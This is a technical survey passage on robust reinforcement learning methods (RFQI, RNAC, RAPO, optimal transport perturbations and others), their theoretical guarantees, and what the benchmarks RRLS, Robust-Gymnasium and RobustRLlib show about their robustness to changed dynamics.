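1. Hold the value estimates fixed and choose the function α that maximises the average of min(V(s'), α(s, a)) − σα(s, a) over the dataset.
2. Fit new estimates Q(s, a) to the targets r + γ [min(V(s'), α(s, a)) − σα(s, a)], where V(s') is the highest Q in the next state.

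One recorded next state per step is enough, because the formula is a plain average over next states. But the KL formula takes the logarithm of an average, so a single sample would give a biased estimate.

Errors in α do not invalidate the bound, as with any dual variable. For the walking robot, whose worst case at radius 0.1 is 8, an output of α = 8 gives 6.4 and α = 12 gives 7.8, both below the true worst case. Errors in V can invalidate the bound. If the dataset contains few falls and the network values the fallen state at 6 instead of 0, the formula gives 8.6, which is above the true worst case.

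The theorem for RFQI bounds how far the learned policy's worst-case return can fall below the best achievable one, assuming that the dataset covers the relevant states and actions. Part of this bound shrinks with more data and more iterations. The rest depends on how well the chosen functions can represent the value estimates and α, and does not shrink with more data. Because the best achievable worst-case return is unknown, a policy within 5 points of it may still have a very low worst-case return.

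### Sets designed for sampling

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, object that earlier methods, including RFQI, assume an oracle that computes the robust update. This seems overstated for RFQI, whose function α is a way to compute that update. Their stronger objection is that methods based on Q-values do not scale to continuous actions. Their method, robust natural actor-critic (RNAC), trains a policy directly and uses uncertainty sets chosen to make the update easy to estimate from samples.

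For the double-sampling set, the simulator produces two next states from the same state and action, and the adversary may give more weight to the worse one. The worst-case average is the expected value of

½ (V₁ + V₂) − δ |V₁ − V₂|

where V₁ and V₂ are the values of the two samples. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues set δ to 1/6, which gives the worse state a weight of two thirds. For the walking robot, both samples are upright with probability 0.81 and differ with probability 0.18. The result is 0.81 × 10 + 0.18 × 3.33 = 8.7, as if the probability of a fall had risen from 0.10 to 0.13.

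If the simulator is deterministic, the two samples are identical and the adversary has no effect. Zhou and colleagues therefore added random noise of at most 0.005 to the actions in their simulated robots. The set then contains only reweighted versions of the transitions that this noise can cause. However, their tests raised the stiffness of Hopper's leg joint from 0 to as much as 50, which sends the robot to entirely different states. Over 30 training runs, RNAC's return fell much more slowly than PPO's as stiffness rose, although its return was slightly lower in the original simulator. The guarantee does not explain this result, because the altered robots lie outside the set.

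The second set works with deterministic simulators. Each state is described by a list of features, and the adversary can shift the average features of the next state by a distance of at most δ. If the critic is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, the most harmful shift lowers the average value by exactly δ‖w‖, where the norm excludes the weight of the constant feature. This formula lets some probabilities become negative, but the bound remains valid because a stronger adversary only lowers it.

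In the neural-network version, Zhou and colleagues penalise the size of all the critic's weights except the last constant, with δ = 0.00001. The network learns its own features, which change during training, and the formula for weighted sums does not determine which kernels such a penalty covers. The policies again lost return more slowly than PPO's, and sometimes had a higher return in the original simulator. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the penalty may simply improve the network's training.

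When the critic is a weighted sum of fixed features, RNAC provably approaches the best robust policy, apart from a sampling error and an approximation error that depends on the features. Reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, or 1/ε³ with the constant step size that the paper recommends in practice. The paper also covers more general policies, which require on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples.

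With double sampling, the proof requires the update to remain a contraction after the critic has been fitted, for which δ < (1 − γ)/(2γ) is a sufficient condition. A δ of 1/6 satisfies it only if γ is below 0.75, and with γ = 0.99, δ must be below about 0.005 to satisfy it. Training can still converge when the condition fails, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Zhou and colleagues also tested RNAC on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to drive to a target. They trained the double-sampling version with action noise between −0.5 and 0.5 and tested it with noise between 1 and 1.5. RNAC's policies reached the target, while PPO's could miss it. The two noise ranges do not overlap, so this test also shows robustness to a change outside the set.

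### Moving the sampled next state

In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) apply the adversary after collecting the data. The robot acts in an ordinary training environment, and a second network then shifts each recorded next state to make it worse. The critic learns from the shifted states, but the robot never experiences them. This makes the method usable on real machines, where deliberate disturbances during training could be dangerous.

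The uncertainty set contains all next-state distributions within a given transport cost of the nominal one. Transport cost generalises the Wasserstein distance by letting the designer choose the cost of moving from one state to another. Queeney and colleagues base this cost on percentage changes in movement. For example, if a joint moves from 0.50 to 0.60 in one step, a 2 per cent perturbation puts it at 0.598 or 0.602.

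Their theorem states that minimising over all distributions in the set is equivalent to finding the most harmful rule for moving each next state to one other state. This needs a further condition, because such a rule cannot split the probability of a single outcome. In the walking example with a Wasserstein radius of 0.1, the worst distribution moves 0.1 of the upright probability to the fallen state and gives an average of 8. A rule must move either all 0.9, which exceeds the radius, or none, which leaves the average at 9. The equivalence does hold if the next states form a continuous range, because the rule can then treat neighbouring states differently. With a deterministic simulator, the rule can represent a small shift at every step but not a rare, large slip.

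The implementation departs from the theorem in two further ways. First, it limits the average perturbation over the recorded data instead of the perturbation at each state and action. Queeney and colleagues argue that exceeding a limit only adds robustness, which is true at the states and actions where the limit is exceeded, but the network may apply too little perturbation elsewhere. Second, the network has to find the harmful shifts by gradient descent. If it misses the worst ones, the critic's values can be too high, as with any imperfect adversary.

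The experiments covered five tasks with a walking robot, a four-legged robot and a pole on a cart. A policy counted as safe if it broke a safety condition in at most 100 of 1,000 steps on average. The perturbations averaged 2 per cent. The table shows rewards and safety costs, relative to standard safe training, over a range of altered test environments.

| Training | Safe test cases | Reward | Safety cost |
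|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimal transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary controls 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Adversary controls 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Domain randomization | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Policies trained with perturbed recorded states were about as safe as those trained against the stronger adversary. They also achieved a higher reward, and their training did not require disturbing the robot. Domain randomization achieved the highest reward, but only when it varied the parameter that later changed. The title of Queeney and colleagues' paper refers to "robustness guarantees", but 13 per cent of the test cases were unsafe. They write that they did not expect safety in every test because training considers only a specific set of environments,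 but they do not show which test environments fall inside that set.

### Following the worst case as the policy changes

Changing a policy can also change which transition kernel is worst for it. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects policy gradients, the derivatives a learning algorithm uses to adjust a policy.

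Suppose a policy with one adjustable number θ earns 5 + θ under one kernel and 5 − θ under another. Its worst-case return is the lower of the two, which is highest at θ = 0, where both kernels are equally bad. An algorithm that picks the first kernel and holds it fixed will raise θ, and one that picks the second will lower it, but either change reduces the worst-case return. Hafsi and colleagues therefore derive a separate derivative for each direction of change, using all the kernels that tie for worst.

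For tasks with a fixed number of steps and finitely many states and actions, the formulas are exact and give an algorithm that never lowers the worst-case return from one round to the next. The algorithm's limits are policies that no small change improves, though they need not be the best overall. With continuous states, the formulas require stability conditions, and an ordinary gradient exists only if the worst case is unique.

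The neural-network version builds on this last case. Its critic estimates the dual formula, and the policy update also accounts for how later values depend on the policy. On small problems, the learned policies came close to those computed by exact robust dynamic programming. The tests also included a continuous control problem, which has no exact solution for comparison. Hafsi and colleagues mention another actor-critic method from 2026, by Coache and Jaimungal, that considers all models within a Wasserstein distance but optimises a measure of risk instead of the expected return.

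### RAPO: a learned temperature and a reweighted ensemble

Kim and Sreenath's robust adversarial policy optimization (RAPO) combines a dual formula with an adversarial choice of simulators. Its nominal kernel is a mixture of deterministic simulators that differ in mass, friction and other parameters. The dual formula handles harmful next states within this mixture, and the adversarial choice changes the mixture itself.

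The first part uses the KL formula with radius ε. Solving for the best inverse temperature η at every recorded step would be slow, so a network called AdvNet predicts η from the state and, optionally, the action. For each step, RAPO draws m next states from the mixture, asks the critic for their values and computes the target

r + γ [ −(1/η) ln( average of e^(−ηV) ) − ε/η ]

A bisection search corrects AdvNet's prediction so that the reweighted samples stay at the permitted KL distance. The correction matters because the training loss, as printed, falls when AdvNet lowers the target, whereas the dual formula takes the maximum over all η. In the walking example, η = 0.01 gives a bound of 4.51 and the best η gives 8, so minimising the loss alone would push AdvNet towards the looser bound.

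Kim and Sreenath prove that an error of size d in η changes the worst-case value by an amount proportional to d², so small errors matter little. This result assumes an exact average over next states. With 16 samples, an outcome with a probability of 1 per cent is missing 85 per cent of the time, and the formula then gives it zero probability.

The second part gives each simulator k a score h_k and a weight

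w_k ∝ ρ_k e^(−βh_k)

where ρ_k is its starting weight. RAPO raises β until the KL distance between the new weights and the starting ones reaches a second limit, κ. For example, take four equally weighted simulators with scores of 10, 9, 8 and 4. If κ = 0.12, then β is about 0.2 and the weights become 14, 17, 21 and 47 per cent.

In the derivation, h_k comes from the policy's value function in simulator k. The algorithm instead uses one critic for all simulators and looks only one step ahead. If extra mass does little harm in one step but makes the robot fall a second later, the algorithm's score can greatly underestimate the danger.

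On Walker2d, Kim and Sreenath scaled mass, inertia, friction and torque one at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value, with five training runs per setting. Within the training range of 0.8 to 1.2, RAPO's return was close to that of ordinary PPO. Outside it, PPO collapsed, domain randomization declined more slowly, RARL was unstable, and RAPO declined only modestly. Raising friction above its normal value had no effect on any method, so the upper half of the friction test is uninformative. Removing either AdvNet or the reweighting made the policies less robust, and removing both led to the steepest decline.

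The quadrotor test, also in simulation, was harder. A 0.28-kilogram drone had to move a payload on a flexible cable along a set path. In training, the payload weighed up to 0.25 kilograms and the cable was up to 0.5 metres long. In the changed environment, these values were 0.5 kilograms and 1 metre, and the random forces were up to twice as strong. A crash meant touching the ground, tilting by more than 60 degrees or straying more than 1 metre from the path.

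| Training | Crashes, changed environment | Tracking error, changed environment (cm) | Tracking error, training range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO has the lowest tracking error, even though the errors include only episodes without a crash, which favours the methods that crashed often. The crash rates are less reliable. The paper reports 20 episodes, but 12 and 16 per cent of 20 are not whole numbers, so at least those two rates must come from a different number of episodes. A controller with a true crash rate of 14 per cent would also complete 20 episodes without a crash about one time in twenty. The test therefore clearly distinguishes RAPO from PPO, but not from domain randomization.

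### Does RAPO's robustness extend beyond its simulators?

Kim and Sreenath criticize other methods for leaving gaps between sampled environments, and write that with RAPO "robustness is guaranteed beyond the finite set of sampled environments". A small example shows what the KL set covers. Suppose a push gives an object a velocity of 1 metre per second divided by its relative mass. Simulators with relative masses of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 then produce velocities of 1.25, 1.00 and 0.83 metres per second. A KL adversary can change how often each velocity occurs, but it cannot produce 0.67, the velocity at a relative mass of 1.5, because the mixture gives that outcome a probability of zero.

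The set contains kernels that match no single simulator, such as one under which the mass seems to jump between 0.8 and 1.2 from step to step. In this sense, the robustness goes beyond the sampled environments. But a robot with a constant relative mass of 0.9 is outside the set, because its velocity of 1.11 is not one of the three velocities.

Even the sampled simulators may be outside the set of dynamics that the guarantee covers. A robot whose mass never changes follows one simulator at every step. If 16 equally weighted simulators all give different next states, the KL divergence from the mixture to any one of them is ln 16, or about 2.8. The guarantee covers a fixed simulator only if RAPO's limits are large enough to allow that divergence. Adding simulators fills the gaps between the sampled masses but increases the divergence.

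An appendix to the paper proves that the results for a finite ensemble of K simulators approach those for the full continuous range of parameters, with an error proportional to 1/√K. The designer drew the simulators from that range, so the proof does not cover a mass of 1.5 if the range ended at 1.2. The constant in the error contains the factor e^(BH), where B is the largest permitted inverse temperature and H is the range of values. If BH is 10, this factor is about 22,000.

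Kim and Sreenath also support the claim that RAPO leaves no blind spots with maps of estimated value over the whole range from 0.5 to 1.5. These maps use the critic's own one-step-ahead estimates, so they cannot reveal an error in the critic. The measured returns on Walker2d and the quadrotor are much better evidence that the policies work outside the training range. Like the RARL results, these returns are experimental, and the KL guarantee does not imply them.

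### What maximum-entropy training guarantees

Some common algorithms may be robust without an explicit adversary. Soft actor-critic, for example, uses maximum-entropy training, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions random. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proved that such training gives a lower bound on the return under certain changes in dynamics.

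Consider runs of T steps with positive rewards and no discounting. Let P be the nominal kernel and P̃ the changed one. The set contains every P̃ for which

E[ Σₜ ln Σ P(s' | sₜ, a') / P̃(s' | sₜ, a') ] ≤ ε

where the inner sum runs over all actions a' and next states s', and the average is over the policy's runs in the nominal environment. For every such P̃, the policy's return J satisfies

ln J(π, P̃) ≥ ln T + E[ Σₜ ( (1/T) ln r + H(s') + H(a) ) ] − ε

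H(a) and H(s') are the entropies (randomness) of the action and the next state. The proof starts from the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. This turns the return under P̃ into an average over nominal runs, minus the average logarithm of P/P̃. A standard inequality then shows that this average logarithm is at most ε minus the two entropies. A more random policy therefore has a higher bound, all else equal.

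If a transition can happen in the nominal environment but not in the changed one, the ratio is infinite and the set excludes the changed environment. This rules out a heavier torso in a deterministic simulator, for example. The bound applies to training with the logarithm of the reward plus the entropy of the next state, so it does not directly cover soft actor-critic with its usual reward.

The bound can be very loose for a policy that strongly favours one action. Suppose that a deterministic task lasts ten steps and offers two actions, each with a reward of 1 per step. The changed environment diverts the agent with probability 0.1 at each step, after which the agent may receive almost no reward. Any policy avoids diversion for all ten steps with probability 0.349, so its expected return is at least 3.49. The theorem gives exactly this bound for a policy that chooses the two actions with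 equal probability. For one that chooses the first action 90 per cent of the time, it gives only 0.09, although the two policies do equally well.

### From a trained critic to a valid bound

The theorems behind these methods assume exact solutions to the optimisation problems, or include an error term for inexact ones. Gradient training produces a policy, a critic and an adversary, but usually cannot show how far they are from optimal. A suboptimal policy can still have a valid performance bound, but errors in the critic or adversary can make that bound false.

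The assumption that the function class is adequate is hard to check. Zhou and colleagues' approximation error measures how well the chosen functions can represent the robust values, but nobody knows those values for Walker. A larger network may reduce the error, but the size of the remaining error would still be unknown.

Data coverage is often the weakest point. A critic trained on data with few falls can overvalue them, as in the RFQI example, and this error affects every method that relies on the critic's estimates. Adding more samples of ordinary walking does not correct the error.

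WR2L, RFQI, RNAC, optimal transport perturbations, RAPO and the neural-network version of Hafsi and colleagues' method all output a policy, and most also output a critic. None of them outputs a proved lower bound on the trained policy's return over the method's stated set of transition kernels. Proving that the critic's estimate is such a bound would require checking that the robust Bellman inequality holds in every state.

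If there are finitely many states and the nominal kernel is known, this check is possible even when a neural network chooses the actions. Robust dynamic programming can evaluate the trained policy exactly, regardless of how training went. For continuous states, a verifier such as the one used for certified controllers would have to prove that the inequality holds throughout a region and that no kernel in the set takes the robot out of it.

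## What do independent tests of the two approaches show?

Researchers who propose a robust method usually test it themselves and choose the tasks, competing methods and settings, which gives their method an advantage. Shared benchmarks remove part of that advantage because other people run all the methods on the same tasks. These benchmarks are very important for neural-network policies because such policies rarely come with a proven bound on return.

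An early outside test gave RARL little support. Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, trained RARL to balance a pole on a cart, along with a variant that uses several adversaries and two ordinary algorithms, PPO and SAC. Glossop then pushed the top of the pole. Under random pushes, neither adversarial method did noticeably better than the ordinary ones. PPO coped best with brief pushes, and RARL did best only under weak pushes in a sawtooth pattern. These results are disappointing because RARL trains on external forces. Glossop did not test changes in mass or friction. The scoring was also flawed, because SAC sometimes scored higher when it dropped the pole sooner and its run had fewer steps.

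### RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium

In 2024, Zouitine and colleagues published RRLS, the first suite built specifically to compare robust methods under changed dynamics. Their main comparison used five simulated robots with three variable parameters each. They built every method on TD3, trained it ten times for 5 million steps each, and tested the policies on a uniform grid over the parameter ranges. The table shows scores averaged over the five robots. On both measures, TD3 trained only at the reference parameters scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1.

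| Method | Worst-case score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| TD3, reference parameters only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversary mixed into the agent's actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |

RARL raised the worst-case return above that of ordinary training but lowered the average, and domain randomization beat it on both measures. On individual robots, domain randomization had the better worst-case return for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, while RARL did better for Ant and a humanoid that had to stand up. (The paper's discussion mistakenly swaps these two groups.) The humanoid result is very weak evidence because the scores differ by 0.4, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 4.1.

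The parameter ranges in RRLS are extreme. One of Ant's front legs can weigh up to 75 times its reference mass, and Walker's friction can range from a seventh of its reference value to almost six times that value. Domain randomization and M2TD3 trained on the same ranges used to build the test environments, so their scores do not measure their performance outside those ranges.

RRLS also omits one of the two approaches. Zouitine and colleagues implemented only methods that can draw training samples from the whole uncertainty set. They write that methods restricted to the nominal kernel are "more mathematically founded" but perform worse, although their experiments include none of these methods.

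*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks in which a tester can disturb the observations, the actions or the environment, at every step or only occasionally. Its tests of PPO show how fragile an ordinary policy can be. On HalfCheetah, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced a policy's return from 5,751 to 3,790 when added to its actions, and to 901 when added to its observations.

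Their tests of changed dynamics are less informative. They ran OMPO, an algorithm designed for learning under shifting dynamics, on Ant with varying gravity and wind, and on Hopper with varying torso and foot length. OMPO earned a much lower return than it did without these changes. But they did not run an ordinary algorithm under the same changes, so the results do not show whether OMPO helped. The dynamics also varied during training, so the tests measured learning in a changing environment rather than how well a finished policy performs in a new one. The comparison did not include RARL or RFQI.

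Schott and colleagues describe both suites as young, with few users so far.

### What RobustRLlib found

The broadest comparison is RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026. Two of its authors had worked on Robust-Gymnasium, and one of those two co-wrote RSC, a method in the comparison. Nobody on the RobustRLlib team invented RARL or RFQI.

The main grid covers 20 algorithms, six standard and 14 robust, under 220 test conditions. Half the conditions are for online methods and half for offline ones, which learn from fixed datasets. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times, froze the policies and ran each for 20 episodes per condition. A further 44 conditions compare types of disturbance, mainly on Hopper, and nine more test disturbances both combined and separately, for a total of 273.

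Of the 220 conditions in the main grid, 212 change the dynamics and eight alter the agent's actions. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, each condition changes gravity, the robot's body or the strength of its motors. The mildest changes multiply one of these by 0.9 or 1.1, and the strongest by 0.6 or 1.4. These changes are much smaller than the largest in RRLS.

Chen and colleagues convert returns into scores, usually with 0 for the return of a random policy and 100 for that of a good reference policy. Robust methods beat standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the strongest. On Walker2d, 10.3 points correspond to a difference in return of about 470.

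Both groups did worse as the changes grew, but the robust group lost 5.2 points more than the standard group, which is surprising for methods designed to resist change. One possible reason is that much of the robust group's early lead comes from better general performance, which shows even when the environment has hardly changed. Another is that most policies fail under strong changes, so the scores bunch near the bottom.

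The overall gap also depends on which algorithms are in each group. Six of the 14 robust methods learn online, but only two of the six standard ones do. Comparing each robust method with the algorithm it builds on is cleaner. The table gives the gain from each comparison in points, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Group of methods | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over the average standard method |
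|---|---|---|
| Online, with altered simulator (includes RARL and domain randomization) | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Online, with altered learning rule or data | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Offline, with altered learning rule (includes RFQI) | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Offline, with altered data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
| Offline, with a generative model of the environment | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

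The last row shows how much the base algorithm matters. The generative methods all build on IQL, a strong offline algorithm. They beat the average standard method by 9.8 points, but IQL itself by only 2.5.

Chen and colleagues conclude that methods that explicitly model changes in dynamics withstand them better. The group averages only weakly support this for online methods. Online methods that alter the simulator gained 9.6 points over the average standard method, and the others gained 9.5, even though almost every condition in the grid changes the dynamics.

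The support comes mainly from the Hopper tests, where domain randomization with SAC did best under changed dynamics. Changed dynamics were tested in five settings. Three weaken or vary the motors, one pushes the torso with 60 newtons for 12 steps at a time, and one adds random noise to the robot's state. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that falsifies the observations, did best in the tests of false observations and corrupted actions.

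### Why the results do not rank RARL against RFQI

Chen and colleagues plot a score for each method but report numerical gains only for groups of methods, so RARL's contribution to its group is hard to isolate. They built RARL on both PPO and TRPO, but TRPO is not among the six standard methods, so the gain of 6.6 over base algorithms appears to average two methods, RARL with PPO and domain randomization with SAC. RARL could have gained about 1 point and domain randomization about 12, or the other way round.

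The gain of 3.8 comes from a single method that trains against false observations, and it excludes RFQI because RFQI has no matching base algorithm. RFQI is one of three methods counted in its group's 2.9-point gain over the average standard method, the smallest gain of the five groups. Neither figure measures how much RFQI's worst-case calculation helped.

Even separate scores would not show which approach is better, because the methods were trained under very different conditions. The table lists these conditions for the three walking and running robots.

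| | RARL | Domain randomization | RFQI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of data | Simulator with an adversary pushing at up to 5 newtons | Simulator with gravity, body and motors varied by up to 10 per cent | About a million recorded steps from the normal simulator |
| Base algorithm | PPO or TRPO | SAC | Fitted Q-iteration |
| Training | 2 million steps | 1 million steps | 500,000 updates on batches of 1,000 |
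| Policy tested | Last | Last | Best one saved during training |

The most important difference between RARL and RFQI is where their data comes from. RARL collects new data as it learns, while RFQI has only recorded data, which for these robots comes from policies of medium skill. Chen and colleagues suggest that the small gains of offline methods may be partly due to datasets that cover few of the tested conditions. RFQI could therefore score poorly because of its data rather than its uncertainty set.

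The two approaches also share only some of their tests, those on three walking and running robots. Online methods were otherwise tested on a robot arm, a simple maze and a racing car, and offline methods on a robotic hand opening a door, a different maze and a lunar lander.

Domain randomization's lead over RARL is hard to interpret because domain randomization used SAC as its base algorithm and RARL did not. Algorithms such as SAC, which reuse old data, generally scored higher on the walking and running robots, while PPO and similar algorithms did better in the simple maze and on the race track. Some of domain randomization's lead on Hopper may therefore come from SAC. Comparing the two methods with PPO as the base algorithm for both would help separate the effect of the base algorithm from that of domain randomization.

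There is also no single obvious way to equalise the budgets. PPO used twice as many simulator steps as SAC, but half as much computing time on Walker2d (0.8 hours compared with 1.6). ATLA-SA-PPO trained for about 5 million steps, following its inventors' settings. It also uses information from the last 100 steps, which may help it infer a hidden change in the robot. Its strong results therefore have several possible causes besides its adversary.

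### How closely training resembled the tests

Domain randomization trained policies on the kinds of change that appear in the tests. On the three walking and running robots, it varied gravity, body and motors, the three quantities that the main grid changes. This overlap between training and testing can matter a great deal, as it did in the safety experiments by Queeney and colleagues.

Training covered factors from 0.9 to 1.1. The mildest tests used values at the ends of that range, and all the others used values outside it. The results under stronger changes show that domain randomization can help beyond its training range, at least when the quantities that change are the ones varied in training.

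RARL's adversary could not reproduce even the mildest change in gravity. With the reference masses in RRLS, Hopper's torso and thigh together weigh about 73 newtons, so a 10 per cent change in gravity changes their weight by about 7.3 newtons, whereas the adversary could push the foot with at most 5 newtons. RARL could therefore score badly on this test even if it had learned to withstand its adversary, but a good score would be evidence that its robustness carries over to other changes.

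RFQI had a similar mismatch. It used a total variation radius of 0.5 on Hopper and 0.3 on the other two robots. These simulators are deterministic, so even a 10 per cent change in gravity gives a total variation distance of 1. The tests with changed gravity therefore fall outside RFQI's uncertainty set, so a low return in them would not contradict a guarantee for that set.

The choice of score also affects which methods do well. RobustRLlib averages over test conditions, which favours domain randomization. In RRLS, domain randomization had the best average score and M2TD3 had the best worst-case score. RobustRLlib does not include M2TD3 or later methods such as IWOCS and RAPO, so its results do not show whether the same pattern would appear there.

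A policy can also earn a high return while failing in a way that matters to the user. In another RobustRLlib test, a simulated arm had to open a drawer under changed friction, damping and delays. Domain randomization with PPO opened it in 99.6 per cent of episodes, but kept the arm's joints within the allowed strain limit in none of them. SPiDR, a method that penalises unsafe outcomes when its simulators' predictions differ, opened the drawer equally often and stayed within the limit in 84 per cent of episodes.

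Testing one change at a time, as the main grid does, can make a policy look safer than it is. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online and offline methods, ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL, under several disturbances at once. On both tasks, changed dynamics lowered scores more than any other single disturbance, and all the disturbances together cut each method's score to less than half of its normal value.

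### What a grid can establish

Extending grid results to the values in between requires a limit on how fast the return can change. Suppose that changing a parameter x by one unit can change the expected return J by at most L. If x₁ is a tested value, then

J(x) ≥ J(x₁) − L × |x − x₁|

Walker's friction in RRLS ranges from 0.1 to 4.0. Ten evenly spaced test values, including both ends, are 0.433 apart, so every friction value is within 0.217 of a tested one. Suppose the return is at least 600 at all ten values and changes by at most L per unit of friction. If L is 1,000, the return is at least 600 − 217 = 383 over the whole range. If L is 3,000, the lower bound is −50, which is useless when rewards are never negative.

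The deduction grows with the number of parameters. The hardest Walker environment also varies torso mass from 0.1 to 5.0 and thigh mass from 0.1 to 6.0. If a tester tries ten values of each parameter, an environment can be as far as 0.217, 0.272 and 0.328 from the nearest tested values. If L is 1,000 for each parameter, the deductions total 817. The tester would need 75 values per parameter to bring that total below 100, which means testing 421,875 environments instead of 1,000.

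Further tests can only put a lower bound on L, because the return may change faster between the tested values than the measured rate. For example, if Tanabe and colleagues' Hopper policies collapse between friction values of 2.0 and 3.0, L is at least 2,440 for these policies, and it could be far higher if they fail suddenly within that range.

Mathematics can supply a limit when neighbouring environments have similar transition kernels. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that, after every state and action, the two next-state distributions are within a total variation distance d. The values of different states can differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so the change in one transition can alter the average value of the next state by at most d/(1 − γ). Adding up the discounted effects over all steps gives

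difference in return ≤ γd / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 9,900d. Returns lie between 0 and 100 here, so limiting the error to even one point requires d to be at most about 0.0001. In a deterministic simulator, d is usually 1, so the formula gives no useful limit, and a grid, however fine, leaves the values between its points unproved.

### What 300 random environments can establish

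Testers can avoid the need for L by drawing environments at random and making a weaker claim. They first define failure, for example as an expected return below 600, and choose a distribution over environments, such as equal chances for all points in the parameter box. Let p be the probability that an environment drawn from this distribution makes the policy fail. If the draws are independent, the probability of finding no failures in 300 environments is

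(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If p is 1 per cent, this probability is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049. A larger p makes it smaller still. A policy that fails in 1 per cent or more of environments would therefore pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives the exact limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

After 300 successes, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure share is below about 1 per cent. This means that a policy whose true failure share is above that limit would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. The next table gives the limits for other numbers of environments.

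| Environments tested, no failures | Upper limit on failure share |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The calculation does not depend on the number of parameters, so 300 draws give the same limit for Walker's three as for the 95 that Peng and colleagues randomised for their robot arm. By contrast, a grid with only two values for each of those 95 parameters would contain about 4 × 10²⁸ environments.

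A policy that fails in only a small share of environments can still have a terrible worst case. Suppose that Walker always falls at once when friction is below 0.12. If testers draw friction uniformly between 0.1 and 4.0, about 0.5 per cent of environments are this slippery, and there is a 21 per cent chance that none of 300 draws includes one. The policy then passes, and the claim that it fails in less than 1 per cent of environments is true, but its worst-case return is still close to zero. More draws reduce the permitted share of failures, but no finite number can rule out every bad environment, as a worst-case guarantee must.

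The limit that 300 successes place on the failure share also applies only to the distribution that the testers chose. Floors with friction below 0.12 may be rare in a uniform draw but common in a deployment outside a warehouse in winter.

The testers must also determine whether the policy fails in each environment. One lucky episode does not show that the expected return is above 600. They can either run enough episodes to estimate the average return or define failure as an event in a single run, such as a fall. In the second case, they draw a new environment for each run, and the limit applies to the share of runs that end in a fall.

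The 1 per cent limit on the failure share holds only if the policy is fixed before the test. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions during training, tries them all on the same 300 environments and reports one that never failed. Because each version could pass by luck, the probability that at least one version with a failure share of p or more passes is at most 20 × (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Keeping this bound below 5 per cent raises the limit to about 2 per cent. If the reported version also passed a test on 300 fresh environments, the 1 per cent limit would apply again.

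None of these limits applies directly to RobustRLlib, because Chen and colleagues chose its conditions at fixed intervals, not at random. The main grid has only 24 changed environments for an online Hopper policy. Even if these had been drawn independently at random from a distribution and the policy had passed in all of them, it could still fail in more than a tenth of the environments in that distribution.
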